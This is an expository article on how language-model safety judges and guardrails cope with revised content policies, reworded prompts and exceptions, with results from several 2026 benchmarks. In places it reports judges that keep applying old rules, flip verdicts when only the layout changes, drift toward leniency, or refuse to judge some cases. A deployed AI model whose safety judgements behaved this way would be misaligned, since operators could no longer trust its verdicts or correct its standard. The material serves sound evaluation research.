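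Five reviewers had to agree unanimously on the wording of the questions. Because language models often confused ethnicity, national origin, religion and immigration status, the reviewers put all four into one question. That works as long as the policy treats them alike, but a policy can start to treat characteristics differently. Meta's revised policy, for example, now permits an insult based on sexual orientation that it forbids when based on religion. A single question about protected characteristics couldn't express that exception.

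Splitting the rule doesn't remove its vagueness either. The forum's moderators now know that their verdict on the knives joke depends on q₃, but they still don't know whether a joke "presents" people as dangerous when it repeats the idea to mock it. Meta's policy has an exception for satire that mocks or criticises the offending material. The forum could add a similar exception with a fourth question and the operator "not", if its moderators agreed.

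### How criteria change while people grade

Moderators may not know what they think about the knives joke until they have to judge it. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, call this "criteria drift". People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading helps them work out their criteria. People's standards can drift in this way even if the evaluator stays the same.

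They observed it in nine industry practitioners who had experience building systems with language models. GPT-3.5-Turbo had listed up to three well-known people or other entities mentioned in each of 100 tweets, and the participants had to devise automatic checks for these lists. They used a tool called EvalGen, which suggests criteria, asks the user to grade some outputs as good or bad, and selects the checks that best match the grades. The participants had up to 40 minutes and explained their thinking aloud.

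Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing kinds of bad output they had not expected. At least as many reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two first rejected any list that contained something other than a proper noun, then decided to accept lists in which most entries were proper nouns. Two others had the same rule against hashtags, but if the tweet contained "#Nike", one wanted "Nike" left out and the other wanted it kept without the symbol. This disagreement only appeared when they met such a case. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they did not consider bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

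This was a small study of a technical task, and none of the criteria were ethical. Still, if people can't agree in advance on what "no hashtags" means, they are unlikely to agree on "dangerous" or "demeaning" without looking at cases. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have solved the problem. They compare it with the law, where courts never completely settle their criteria because new cases keep arising.

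*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found similar changes among both domain experts and lay users. Some of their earlier concerns became less prominent after they saw outputs, perhaps because the concrete examples narrowed their attention. The paper questions whether people are discovering what they value or fitting their criteria to the examples in front of them. Moderators who rewrite their rule after a week of clinic jokes could easily end up with a rule that fits only clinic jokes. They can reduce this risk by choosing varied posts and testing the revised rule on a fresh batch.

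The intended standard may therefore still be unsettled when someone first drafts the new rule. Moderators should judge difficult posts before they finalise the text (one of Shankar's participants suggested at least 20 examples) and revisit their earlier verdicts whenever they change a criterion. Otherwise, some reference labels will reflect a standard they have since abandoned. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a checklist for people who use language models as judges, includes questions about whether the criteria changed after tuning, when the tuning stopped and whose values the criteria embed.

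### When people disagree

The moderators have to resolve an ambiguous rule themselves rather than leave it to language models. *Agreement Without Alignment* tested procedures that clarify rubrics without any human labels, and found that the judge models then agreed more with one another but no more with people. The right way to resolve the ambiguity depends on why the moderators disagree.

Sometimes annotators disagree because one of them has missed something, such as a name in the middle of a long post. Another opinion usually settles this. Mullick and colleagues had two annotators label each item and brought in a third when they differed. Shankar and colleagues suggest majority voting or correcting for each grader's accuracy. These methods make sense when there is a right answer that some people missed.

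If moderators understand "presents as dangerous" differently, a vote would settle one post but leave the rule ambiguous. They need to define the phrase or split the question, then judge the affected posts again.

They may also agree on everything about the knives joke, including that it mocks a stereotype, and still disagree about whether the forum should allow it. One moderator may think that repeating the stereotype harms people with schizophrenia whatever the author intended, while another thinks members should be free to joke about their own illness. Better wording can't resolve this, and a majority vote would hide the conflict of values. Whoever is responsible for the standard has to choose, and should record the reasons and the objections. The decision can go into the prompt as a borderline example. Until they decide, the forum can use the prompt to instruct the evaluator to send such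 posts to a human, as OpenAI recommends for ambiguous cases, and should not count either verdict on them as an error.

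## Whether the evaluator follows the new rule or its training

Even after the moderators have settled the wording of a rule, the judge model may not apply it. For example, if a platform switches to Meta's current policy, "Gay people are mentally ill" becomes allowed, but the model's training data probably included many similar sentences labelled as hate speech, so the model may still block it. Training can also make a model too lenient. The forum's clinic joke contains no insult and names nobody, so a model that associates harm with slurs and threats may keep allowing it after the moderators have forbidden it.

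*SingGuard* (2026), which presents a family of guardrail models from the Chinese company Ant Group, traces this failure to training under one fixed set of rules. If a kind of content always has the same label, a model can learn to predict the label from the content without using the rules, which does no harm until the rules change.

### Why accuracy can hide the failure

Suppose the forum receives 10,000 posts a day and the revised rule changes the right verdict on 50 of them. An evaluator that ignores the revision but makes no other mistakes is 99.5% accurate. One that applies the revision perfectly but gets 1% of the other posts wrong is about 99.0% accurate. If the forum chooses between them by overall accuracy, it will pick the evaluator that ignores the revision.

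Testing only the affected posts isn't enough either, because an evaluator that blocks every joke about mental illness gets full marks on posts that the revised rule newly forbids. A better test uses boundary pairs, in which the evaluator judges the same case under two rule texts that require opposite verdicts. An evaluator that ignores the rule text gives the same verdict both times, so it always gets one wrong.

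### The same image under two policies

The largest test of this kind is PolicyShiftBench, which *PolicyShiftGuard* introduces for models that judge images. Its 2,000 test items use 265 images, so each image appears with seven or eight different prompts on average. Every prompt contains seven policies, one for each risk category, such as nudity, violence or privacy. The policies imitate those of real services. For example, a social network allows clear photographs of faces and licence plates, while a street-view service forbids both.

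Three AI models first recorded facts about each image, such as whether it shows a licence plate, and a majority vote settled any disagreements. A program then worked out the right label from these facts and the policies, so any change in an image's label comes from a difference between the policies.

The benchmark's main measure is the Policy Shift Score (PSS). For each image x and risk category c, it takes all the pairs of test items whose policies require opposite verdicts, and counts a pair as correct only if the model gets both verdicts right. It then averages over G, the set of all combinations of image and category that have at least one such pair:

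$$s_{x,c} = \frac{\text{pairs with both verdicts right}}{\text{pairs that require opposite verdicts}} \qquad\qquad \text{PSS} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{(x,c)\in G} s_{x,c}$$

The benchmark's social-media and lingerie-shop policies both allow a holiday photograph of a woman in a bikini, but its strict family policy forbids it. That makes two pairs, each consisting of the family policy and one of the others. A model that allows the photograph under all three policies gets two of three verdicts right but neither pair, so it scores 0. A model whose only mistake is blocking it for the lingerie shop has the same accuracy, but it gets one pair right and scores 0.5.

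The table shows averages over the benchmark's two halves, one with policies like those the researchers used to train their own models and one with policies they held back from training. The last two rows are calculated rather than measured. They show what a model could score without reading anything, given that half of all test items require a block.

| Judge | Accuracy | F1 | PSS |
|---|---|---|---|
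| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 74.2% | 70.6% | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% | 57.8% | 45.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3% | 39.8% | 18.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 50.9% | 61.0% | 2.4% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.4% | 19.6% | 1.6% |
| Blocking everything | 50% | 66.7% | 0% |
| Tossing a coin | 50% | 50% | 25% |

An evaluator that blocked every image would get a higher F1 score than GPT-5.4 did. The small open model Qwen2.5-VL-3B nearly did this on the half with familiar policies, where its accuracy was 50.0% and its F1 score was 65.9%. Its F1 score was higher than GPT-5.4's, although it almost never changed its verdict correctly when the policy changed.

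Random guessing would get both verdicts in a pair right 25% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama Guard 4 scored below that, even though their accuracy was above 50%. A tendency to give the same verdict under both policies can explain this, while random errors can't. Their low F1 scores suggest that they usually allowed the image, the opposite of Qwen's tendency.

People scored about 15 percentage points higher than the best general model. Reviewers who saw the image and the policies but not the label were right on 88% of the items in one half of the benchmark and 90% in the other, so the policies were clear enough for people to apply. These were internal reviewers, not trained moderators, and *PolicyShiftGuard* gives no PSS for them. When reviewers could also see the labels, they considered 95% of them reasonable, so even a perfect judge would probably score a little below 100%.

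Larger models narrow the gap slowly. PSS rose from 4.8% for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL to 27.4% for the 72-billion-parameter version, barely better than the coin-flip baseline. Letting a newer Qwen model reason before it answered raised its score from 18.6% to 29.8%, but increased the time per verdict from about a tenth of a second to 13 seconds.

### Deleting a rule and reordering the rest

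If the forum deletes its clause about presenting people as dangerous, the clinic joke should become acceptable again. *LPG* tests whether this happens with text. It takes cases that violate a policy and deletes only the rules that each case violates, so the right verdict becomes "safe".

Qwen3-4B, a small general model from Alibaba, gave the right verdict in 64% of these cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B was right in only 36%, although its developers trained it specifically to follow user-written policies. In the other 64%, it reported a violation even though the policy no longer contained the rule.

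Qwen3-4B's result is less impressive than it looks, because its F1 score was only 27% with the full policy in the prompt, so it missed most violations even when it had the relevant rule. A model that usually answers "safe" will often be right after a rule is deleted, even if the deletion didn't affect its answer. Comparing the version that reasoned with DynaGuard-8B is more informative because their F1 scores were similar, at 55% and 57%.

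When *LPG* removed the whole policy, all three models called nearly everything safe, so DynaGuard's errors aren't simply a fixed tendency to flag certain content. DynaGuard seems to need some rules before it reports a violation, but not necessarily the right one. It may apply a neighbouring rule too broadly, or it may have learned that suspicious content next to a list of rules usually means a violation. In some cases, a remaining rule may actually have covered the content, which would make the new label wrong.

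*LPG* also gave each model the same cases with the same rules in their original order, in reverse and in a random order.

| Model | Accuracy, original order | Average accuracy, new orders | Cases with a consistent verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.6% | 72.8% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 77.3% | 77.7% | 89.1% |
| GuardReasoner-3B | 60.7% | 67.1% | 65.7% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.7% | 74.2% | 86.7% |

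Reordering a list of independent rules shouldn't change any verdict. But when the rules were reordered, Qwen3-4B with reasoning gave inconsistent verdicts on about one case in nine. Its accuracy stayed almost the same because new errors and new correct answers cancelled out. GuardReasoner-3B, a guardrail that reasons before it answers, became more accurate, which suggests that the original order happened to suit it badly. If the forum inserts its new clause at the top of the list, every other rule moves down, and verdicts on posts unrelated to the clause may change.

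### Long policies and unfamiliar concepts

A model may also try to use the rules but fail to work out what they require. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) separates several sources of difficulty. With the help of language models, the researchers wrote 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot, and they paired each one with three policies. The judge has to list every rule the conversation violates, usually five to seven.

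The policies come in three levels. The lowest has about 16 rules, each of which the judge can apply separately. The middle level adds exceptions, which can waive another rule, and conditions, which can make one stricter, for a total of about 29 rules. The highest has about 33 rules and uses invented concepts that the policy defines. A model can't recognise these from training, so it has to rely on the definitions in the prompt.

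The table gives the share of cases in which the judge's list matched the right one exactly.

| Judge and method | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, whole policy | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
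| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

As in OpenAI's test with several policies at once, a single mistake makes the whole answer wrong. If GPT-5.5's errors were independent, an accuracy of about 96% on each rule would produce both its score of 54.0% with 16 rules and its score of 35.3% with 29. On that assumption, its score drops mostly because there are more rules, and exceptions are not much harder for it than ordinary rules. With invented concepts, its implied accuracy per rule falls to about 94%. For gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, the implied accuracy per rule falls from 94% to 87% as soon as rules depend on each other, so it does seem to struggle with exceptions.

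The results from judging one rule at a time fit this reading. In that version of the test, the judge decides whether a single rule was violated and receives the parts of the policy relevant to it. On policies with exceptions, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b's score rose from 2.0% to 42.3%. This supports splitting a policy into separate questions, as LinkedIn's researchers did, though someone must first work out which exceptions belong with which rule. Judging one rule at a time did not improve GPT-5.5's score when the concepts were invented, presumably because the model still had to learn them from the definitions.

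The mistakes on independent rules often came from matching words instead of meaning. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a claim that the chatbot had only reported, or had denied, as one it had endorsed. An evaluator that does this would also misjudge the forum's joke about knives and toast, whose author repeats a stereotype to mock it. When applying exceptions, the models often relied on a phrase that resembled the exception's condition and overlooked details showing that the exception didn't apply.

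More reasoning helped when the policy was complicated. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-5.5 at low and very high reasoning effort, using a score that gives partial credit for nearly correct lists. Higher effort made little difference with independent rules, but it raised the score by 5.5 percentage points with exceptions and 14.5 with invented concepts.

These figures need caution because language models wrote the policies and voted on the labels, and human experts checked only a sample, agreeing with over 90% of it. With 16 or more labels per case, even a small share of wrong labels would make an exact match impossible in many cases. There is also no human baseline to show how often a trained moderator would produce a perfect list. The scores leave out the 7.9% of cases that GPT-5.5 refused to judge, though a working guardrail would need a verdict on them. Real policies rarely consist of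 invented terms, but they often give familiar words new definitions, which may be harder for a model because it can fall back on the old meaning.

### Exceptions to exceptions

Ethical rules often contain exceptions that have exceptions of their own. Suppose the forum's moderators decide to allow jokes that present people with a mental illness as dangerous if the author is mocking the stereotype, but not under a news report about a real attack. Let q₃ again mean that the joke presents people as dangerous, q₄ that it mocks the stereotype, and q₅ that it appears under such a report. With ¬ for "not", this part of the rule is

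$$B = q_3 \land (\neg q_4 \lor q_5)$$

If q₃ is "yes" for the joke about knives and toast, the forum allows it on an ordinary day and blocks it under a report of a stabbing. A model that stops at the first exception allows it in both cases, and a model that overlooks the exception blocks it in both.

Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested rules with this structure in *Confidently Wrong*. Their 225 scenarios cover two immigration requirements, a construction insurance policy and an invented law on certifying spacecraft crews and equipment. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 judged 61 of the 68 spacecraft scenarios correctly. The researchers then ran each of the seven failed scenarios ten more times, and the model was wrong in all 70 runs. Taking a majority vote over repeated verdicts, a common way to reduce random errors, would therefore not have corrected any of the seven.

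All seven errors were wrongful rejections. The model identified that a person or item failed the main requirement but did not properly check whether an exemption applied. Simpson and colleagues then added an instruction to consider each exemption independently. Wrongful rejections fell from seven to four, but the model also approved 20 cases it should have rejected, and overall accuracy fell from 90% to 65%. An operator who rechecked only the original seven failures would have seen an improvement. On the forum, a similar instruction to "always consider whether the author is mocking the stereotype" could lead the evaluator to release many cruel jokes along with the joke about toast.

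The depth of a policy's exceptions seems to matter more than its length. Leading models made no mistakes on 43 scenarios about English-language requirements, which offer several alternative routes but no deep chain of exceptions. Simpson and colleagues work for Aethis, a company that offers a rule engine as an alternative, and they designed the spacecraft law to expose this weakness, so their failure rates are weak evidence of how often ordinary policies cause it. When they repeated the test in April 2026, a model with the same name made only one error in the 68 scenarios. Such results can go out of date within weeks, and the newest models in any of these studies date from the first half of 2026.

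Their engine uses a language model to turn the source text into formal rules, which a program then applies. This guarantees that the program combines exceptions consistently, provided the formal rules are right. On the forum, a few lines of code could likewise combine the judge model's separate answers to q₃, q₄ and q₅.

### Training a model to follow whichever rule it receives

Developers can make a model rely less on its earlier training by training it on the same case under different rules. If the right answer for one image is sometimes "block" and sometimes "allow", the image alone no longer predicts the answer, and the model has to use the rule it is given.

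*PolicyShiftGuard* does this in two stages, starting from Qwen2.5-VL models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The first stage uses 3,000 examples in which the order and the identifying numbers of the policies vary at random, so that the model can't rely on a rule's position. The second uses 1,908 boundary pairs and penalises the model when it does not distinguish clearly between the two policies in a pair. Let s be the model's score for answering "block", and k the smallest difference the developers accept:

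$$L_{\text{pair}} = \max\bigl(0,\; k - [\,s(\text{block} \mid x, R_{\text{block}}) - s(\text{block} \mid x, R_{\text{allow}})\,]\bigr)$$

A model that uses only the image x gives "block" the same score under both policies, so the difference is zero and the penalty is k. The penalty falls to zero once the score under the blocking policy is higher by at least k.

For the larger model, training raised average F1 from 20.6% to 76.9% and PSS from 4.8% to 72.1%, compared with 50.6% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Most of the improvement came from the first stage, which brought F1 to 72.9%. Adding the boundary pairs without the special penalty lowered F1 to 59.2%, so the extra examples hurt performance unless the model also learned to compare them. The second stage mainly shifted performance from familiar policies, where PSS fell from 83.1% to 73.8%, to policies held back from training, where it rose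 from 57.5% to 70.4%.

*SingGuard* applies the same idea to text and images together. Its developers widen or narrow existing rules, add exemptions, or change the evidence the rules require or their priority, then relabel the same content under each edited version. Only some edits change the verdict, so the model also learns when a revision should have no effect. On tests with changed rules, the version of SingGuard that checks the rules one by one was 74.2% accurate, compared with 64.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B, a comparable general model.

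SingGuard's training also tries to reduce the influence of the model's first verdict on its later reasoning. The model gives a quick verdict and may then reason through the policy before giving a final one. Because the quick verdict can bias this reasoning toward the same conclusion, the developers exclude the quick verdict from the part of training that rewards good final answers.

*AdaGuard* works with records of what AI agents did, such as sending a document or changing a file. Some of its 10,939 training examples keep the record the same but change whether the policy permits the action, while others keep the policy and change the agent's behaviour. The developers also reorder and renumber rules without changing the correct verdict, to train against the fault that *LPG* found by shuffling.

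The table compares the accuracy of AdaGuard's 4-billion-parameter version, the model it started from, and DynaGuard. AdaptiveSafety is AdaGuard's own test set. DynaBench comes from DynaGuard's developers, who also used it for training.

| Model | AdaptiveSafety | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B (AdaGuard's starting point) | 59.0% | 51.6% |
| AdaGuard-4B | 89.3% | 71.8% |
| DynaGuard-4B | 67.3% | 74.2% |
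| DynaGuard-8B | 64.1% | 80.1% |

Some of AdaGuard's training carried over to the other test, where its score rose 20 percentage points from its starting point. But each developer's models did best on that developer's own kind of policy, so a high score on the developer's own test is a poor guide to how a model will handle someone else's rules.

*PolicyShiftGuard* shows the same loss within a single benchmark. The larger model's F1 fell from 86.8% on familiar policies to 67.0% on held-back ones, and the smaller model's fell from 85.6% to 47.8%. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which had received no special training, scored higher than both on the held-back policies, at 74.2%.

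One policy accounts for much of the larger PolicyShiftGuard model's drop in accuracy on held-back policies. It is written for an identity-verification service and allows only pictures of identity documents and bank cards. This reverses the usual rule, under which an identity card is a privacy risk and a landscape is harmless. The model got 15.3% of the items under this policy right, compared with 92.0% for Gemini, 51.3% for GPT-5.4 and 17.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On the other held-back policies combined, the PolicyShiftGuard model's accuracy works out at about 80%, compared with 76% for Gemini and with its own 86% on familiar policies.

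The special training carried over fairly well to new policies that resembled the old ones but failed almost completely on one that reversed a familiar judgement. The PSS barely reflected this failure. The larger model's PSS on held-back policies was slightly higher than its accuracy on them, which is odd for a stricter measure. A likely explanation is that the benchmark holds back only one privacy policy, so those images have few or no opposite verdicts to form pairs.

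In all three methods, a developer retrains the model once, hoping that operators can then edit their rules without further training. The second stage of PolicyShiftGuard took 41 minutes on four processors for the larger model, though preparing the examples took much more work. How long the benefit lasts depends on how standards change. The forum's new clause on dangerousness extends a familiar idea about demeaning jokes, and a model trained this way may well handle it. A revision like Meta's, which permits an insult that most safety training treats as hate speech, is closer to the reversed privacy rule. An operator can't tell from a published score which kind of revision it has made, but a few boundary pairs written for its own rule would give some indication.

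## How wording and layout change moral verdicts

An evaluator's verdicts should change when the standard changes and stay the same when someone only rewords or rearranges the prompt. Boundary pairs test whether verdicts change with the standard. Operators often edit prompts without wanting a new standard, but simplifying a sentence, moving a paragraph, or asking for reasons before the verdict instead of after it can each change verdicts.

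### Why an edit that keeps the meaning can matter

A language model can reach different verdicts from two rules that mean the same thing, because it calculates how likely each possible next word is from everything in the prompt, including the phrasing, the order of the parts and the names of the labels. In an obvious case, "blocked" may be so much more likely than "allowed" that rewording makes no difference. When the two are nearly equally likely, a small change can reverse the verdict. According to Scimex's *Chatbots make inconsistent moral judgements*, chatbots could choose differently in dilemmas about self-driving cars when the options were labelled with letters instead of numbers.

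The position of the explanation also matters, because a model writes one word or fragment at a time, and whatever it has written becomes part of the input for the next. The explanation can therefore affect the verdict only if it comes first. If it happens to dwell on stigma, for example, "blocked" becomes more likely.

Suppose the forum's moderators are choosing between two hypothetical wordings of their revised rule:

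- Wording A: "Members may joke about mental illness, unless the joke targets a named person or presents people with a mental illness as dangerous."
- Wording B: "Block jokes about mental illness that target a named person or present people with a mental illness as dangerous. Allow all other jokes about mental illness."

A and B require the same verdict on every joke about mental illness. But A opens with a permission and B opens with an order to block, so a judge model might treat borderline jokes more strictly under B.

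### Random variation and directional shifts

Verdicts can also change when the prompt stays the same, because most models generate words partly at random, to a degree controlled by a setting called temperature. Over many posts, this randomness changes about as many verdicts from "allowed" to "blocked" as the other way. Running the evaluator several times and taking the majority verdict removes much of this variation, but it doesn't remove a directional shift, such as wording B making the model stricter, because that shift persists across runs.

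If the evaluator blocked the joke about knives and toast in 30% of runs under wording A and 70% under wording B (invented rates), two verdicts on the joke would differ with the following probabilities.

| Comparison | One run each | Majority of 11 runs each |
|---|---|---|
| Wording A twice | 42% | 14% |
| Wording A and wording B | 58% | 86% |

Repetition makes the verdicts from each wording more consistent, so the difference between the wordings is easier to see. But the moderators can't use repetition to determine which wording is right.

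*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found a similar effect with real models. Two judges compared pairs of answers to ten questions, repeating each comparison 20 times under each of two equivalent prompts. The majority choice differed between the prompts on two questions for GPT-4o-mini and three for GPT-4.1-mini. However, ten questions is a very small sample, and when a judge is almost evenly split, the majority choice across 20 runs can change by chance.

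A new wording can also make the evaluator stricter on some posts and more lenient on others. Repeated runs won't remove these changes either.

### Everyday dilemmas, retold and judged under different instructions

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) measured how often models' moral verdicts change when the story or the instructions change. They collected 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models judged whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault, or whether there was too little information to decide.

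To measure random variation, the researchers ran each unchanged post three times per model and used the most common verdict as the reference. Their "noise floor" is the share of posts on which the three runs disagreed. They also ran 200 posts 15 times each, and those that got mixed verdicts were more likely to get a different verdict when the story was retold. Rerunning an evaluator can therefore show an operator which cases are fragile.

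Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then rewrote the stories in 11 ways. Surface changes removed a sentence or altered an irrelevant detail, such as the weather. Point-of-view changes retold the story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's slang. Persuasion changes added a sentence such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted."

The instructions changed in three ways. In one version, the model had to give its explanation before its verdict. In another, the instructions moved from the user message to the system message. The third had no instructions, so the model just responded to the story and another model classified its response.

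| Model | Noise floor | Surface | Point of view | Persuasion | Explanation first | System message | No instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 21% | 39% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 13% | 11% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 27% | 19% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 30% | 21% | 69% |
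| Average | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 22.8% | 22.5% | 55% |

Only the last three columns describe prompt edits. The columns on surface, point of view and persuasion show how an evaluator with a fixed prompt might treat two members differently because they describe the same events in different ways. This is a fairness problem that freezing the prompt does not solve.

Some of the flips caused by changes to the story may be reasonable. If the narrator's friends all think she overreacted, that is some evidence that she did. Other flips are harder to defend. In one post, a man questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which often made her anxious. When Gemini replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models went from blaming no one to blaming him.

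The high figure for point of view may include some flips caused by a prompt edit, because the instructions for the retold stories also used different labels, such as "Main_At_Fault" instead of the forum's abbreviations.

Surface changes probably have a small effect on verdicts, especially with GPT-4.1, where the flip rate was nearly twice even the noise floor. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface changes have little effect beyond random variation, since the 7.5% flip rate is below the average noise floor of 8.3%. But the noise floor includes every post on which any of three runs disagrees, whereas a flip compares one new verdict with the reference. An average noise floor of 8.3% implies that two runs of the same prompt disagree on only about 5.5% of posts, which is less than the 7.5% flipped by surface changes.

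### What changing the instructions did

Asking for the explanation first flipped 22.8% of verdicts, well above random variation by either measure. The figures for instructions come from 100 unaltered posts per model, so those for individual models are rough. Still, no layout was safest for every model. Moving the instructions to the system message affected GPT-4.1 most and Claude 3.7 Sonnet least. The system-message version also defined the verdicts more briefly, so these effects may not be due to position alone.

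The 55% figure for removing the instructions is the least useful to an operator, because a working evaluator would always have instructions. It is also the least reliable. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva checked the model that classified the free-form responses, it agreed with their two human raters on only 48% and 56% of them, while the raters agreed with each other on 68%. The study's abstract reports that only 35.7% of verdicts matched across "all three protocols", which appear to include the version without instructions. Across the three layouts with instructions, 59% to 68% of verdicts matched, depending on the model.

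Changing the instructions also flipped more verdicts towards clearing the narrator than towards blaming them. In the 15 reruns of unchanged prompts, 15 changes went towards blame and 20 towards clearing the narrator, roughly what chance would produce. In the larger test of changed instructions, which covered 1,200 original and rewritten stories, 395 went towards blame and 1,715 towards clearing the narrator. Without the version that had no instructions, the counts are 295 and 940, still more than three to one. The researchers had chosen the stories so that GPT-4.1's four main verdicts were equally common, so the ratio might be different for an ordinary mix of posts. Running each version more often wouldn't remove such an imbalance. An operator who changed only the layout could end up with a more forgiving evaluator.

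Letting a model reason at length before it answered barely made its verdicts more consistent across the three layouts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict under all three in 69.2% of cases with extended reasoning and 67.8% without it. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, did so in 61.3% of cases, compared with 58.6% for V3.

### Judging saved outputs again

When an AI developer tests a chatbot, the evaluator scores the chatbot's new answers. If the average score falls after a round of prompt edits, either the answers got worse or the evaluator became stricter. The developer can tell these apart by saving the answers and scoring them again with the evaluator's new prompt. Because the answers and the evaluator's model stay the same, any change in score must come from the new prompt or from random variation.

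*Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, a paper by Yuchen Zhu of Shanghai University for a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, uses this design. Models from three providers scored one another's saved outputs out of 10, partly on whether the outputs had the three required sections. In one comparison, ChatGPT gave the same eight Gemini outputs an average score of 0.0 under the first version of the judge prompt, 8.0 under the second and 10.0 under the third. It marked all eight as lacking the required structure under the first version and none under the other two.

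A separate comparison kept the judge prompt fixed and changed the instructions for producing the outputs. Making the required structure implicit instead of explicit lowered the average score from 7.69 to 2.75. The saved outputs differed, so the drop is not evidence about the judge prompt.

A shift from 0 to 10 is far too large to be random variation, but it comes from eight outputs, one judge and a task about format rather than ethics. Whether a text has three sections is a factual question, so the prompt versions may have stated the requirement differently. The workshop's call for papers also invited exploratory and unfinished work. The result is best read as a warning about method. Zhu recommends fixing the version of the judge prompt and never pooling scores from different versions, because an average across all three wouldn't describe the outputs or any single standard.

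*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) applied the same idea on a much larger scale. Six models each responded once to 400 harmful requests, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the saved responses under 12 prompts with the same definition of harm. Each prompt asked the judge either to check each claim separately or to give an overall judgement, and some prompts also told it that it was an expert. Zhang wrote three wordings of each of the four combinations. The table shows the share of DeepSeek V3's responses that the judge called harmful.

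| Type of prompt | First wording | Second wording | Third wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim by claim, expert role | 15.3% | 13.3% | 33.3% |
| Claim by claim, no role | 21.1% | 17.8% | 35.1% |
| Overall judgement, expert role | 29.0% | 23.0% | 37.4% |
| Overall judgement, no role | 31.8% | 20.3% | 37.5% |

The third wording is the strictest in every row. Repeated runs would probably have given much the same figures, because the temperature was zero, which removes most random variation. Zhang suggests that phrases such as "seasoned content safety specialist" made the judge stricter, but they can't be the whole explanation, because the third wording was also the strictest when the prompt assigned no role.

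Most of the difference came from requests for copyrighted text, where the harmful share varied by 39.6 percentage points, compared with 5.4 points or less in every other category. Whether a loose paraphrase of a song counts as harmful is debatable, and the judge's verdict seems to have depended on the prompt's wording. The harmful share for harassment didn't vary, but only because the judge found no harmful responses there under any prompt. Zhang had no human labels, so the study can't show which wording was most accurate.

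### How much depends on the judge and the task

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) compared how consistent 25 judges were when a prompt was repeated and when it was reworded. The rewordings were slight. One prompt asked, "Is this statement factually correct?" and another, "Is the following statement accurate?" Compared with repeating the prompt, rewording it reduced agreement by an average of 5.7 percentage points on factual statements and 18.1 points when the judges rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5.

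Rerunning a judge with the same prompt does not show whether its ratings depend on the prompt's wording. Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, gave each summary the same rating every time it was run with the same prompt, but changed a third of its ratings when the prompt was reworded.

According to Bellibatlu and colleagues, Hua and others argue that much apparent sensitivity to prompts comes from scoring answers rigidly, and that using a language model as the judge reduces it. That may be true of the models being scored, but it doesn't show that the judge is stable. In *JudgeSense*, the judges had to choose from a few fixed labels, so loose scoring can't explain the changes in their verdicts.

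*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) compared rewording a policy with changing its strictness. The judges decided whether AI agents had acted safely. Three annotators first confirmed that each rewording kept the policy's meaning. Some rewordings changed the sentence structure, some replaced phrases such as "must not" with "is prohibited from", and some moved exceptions from individual rules to a section at the front.

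These edits flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the rate for identical reruns, and moving the exceptions had the largest effect on three of the four main judges. Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one flipped between 32% and 71%, almost all from "unsafe" to "safe". The judges therefore reacted much more strongly to a real change than to meaningless edits, although Weng and colleagues conclude that they react about equally to both. In one of the two main test sets, human labels differed on only about a tenth of the cases, but such cases made up half of the sample drawn from that set. On an ordinary mix of cases, rewording would probably flip fewer verdicts.

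The larger GPT-5.6 Sol showed no extra flips from rewording, so better judge models may greatly reduce this problem. But the four main judges were cheaper models, the kind operators choose when they have many cases to judge. A forum using one of them could change some of its verdicts just by moving the exception for named people to the top of its rules. Reordering rules also changed verdicts in *LPG*'s test.

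## Revisions that pass their tests and still shift the standard

An operator who tests every edit can still miss a change in the standard, because an edit can ruin the evaluator's verdicts on one kind of case while barely changing its overall accuracy. Both small rewordings and careful attempts to improve a prompt can do this.

### How a large test hides a small change

Suppose the forum's moderators keep 500 test posts with reference labels, and the evaluator judges 450 of them (90%) correctly. Ten of the 500 are harmless jokes that members make about their own illness, like the one about sharing a flat with depression. After somebody tightens the rule text, the evaluator blocks all ten. It now judges 440 posts correctly, so its accuracy falls to 88%.

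The standard error of the original figure shows how much it would typically vary if the moderators had happened to pick a different 500 posts:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{500}} \approx 0.013$$

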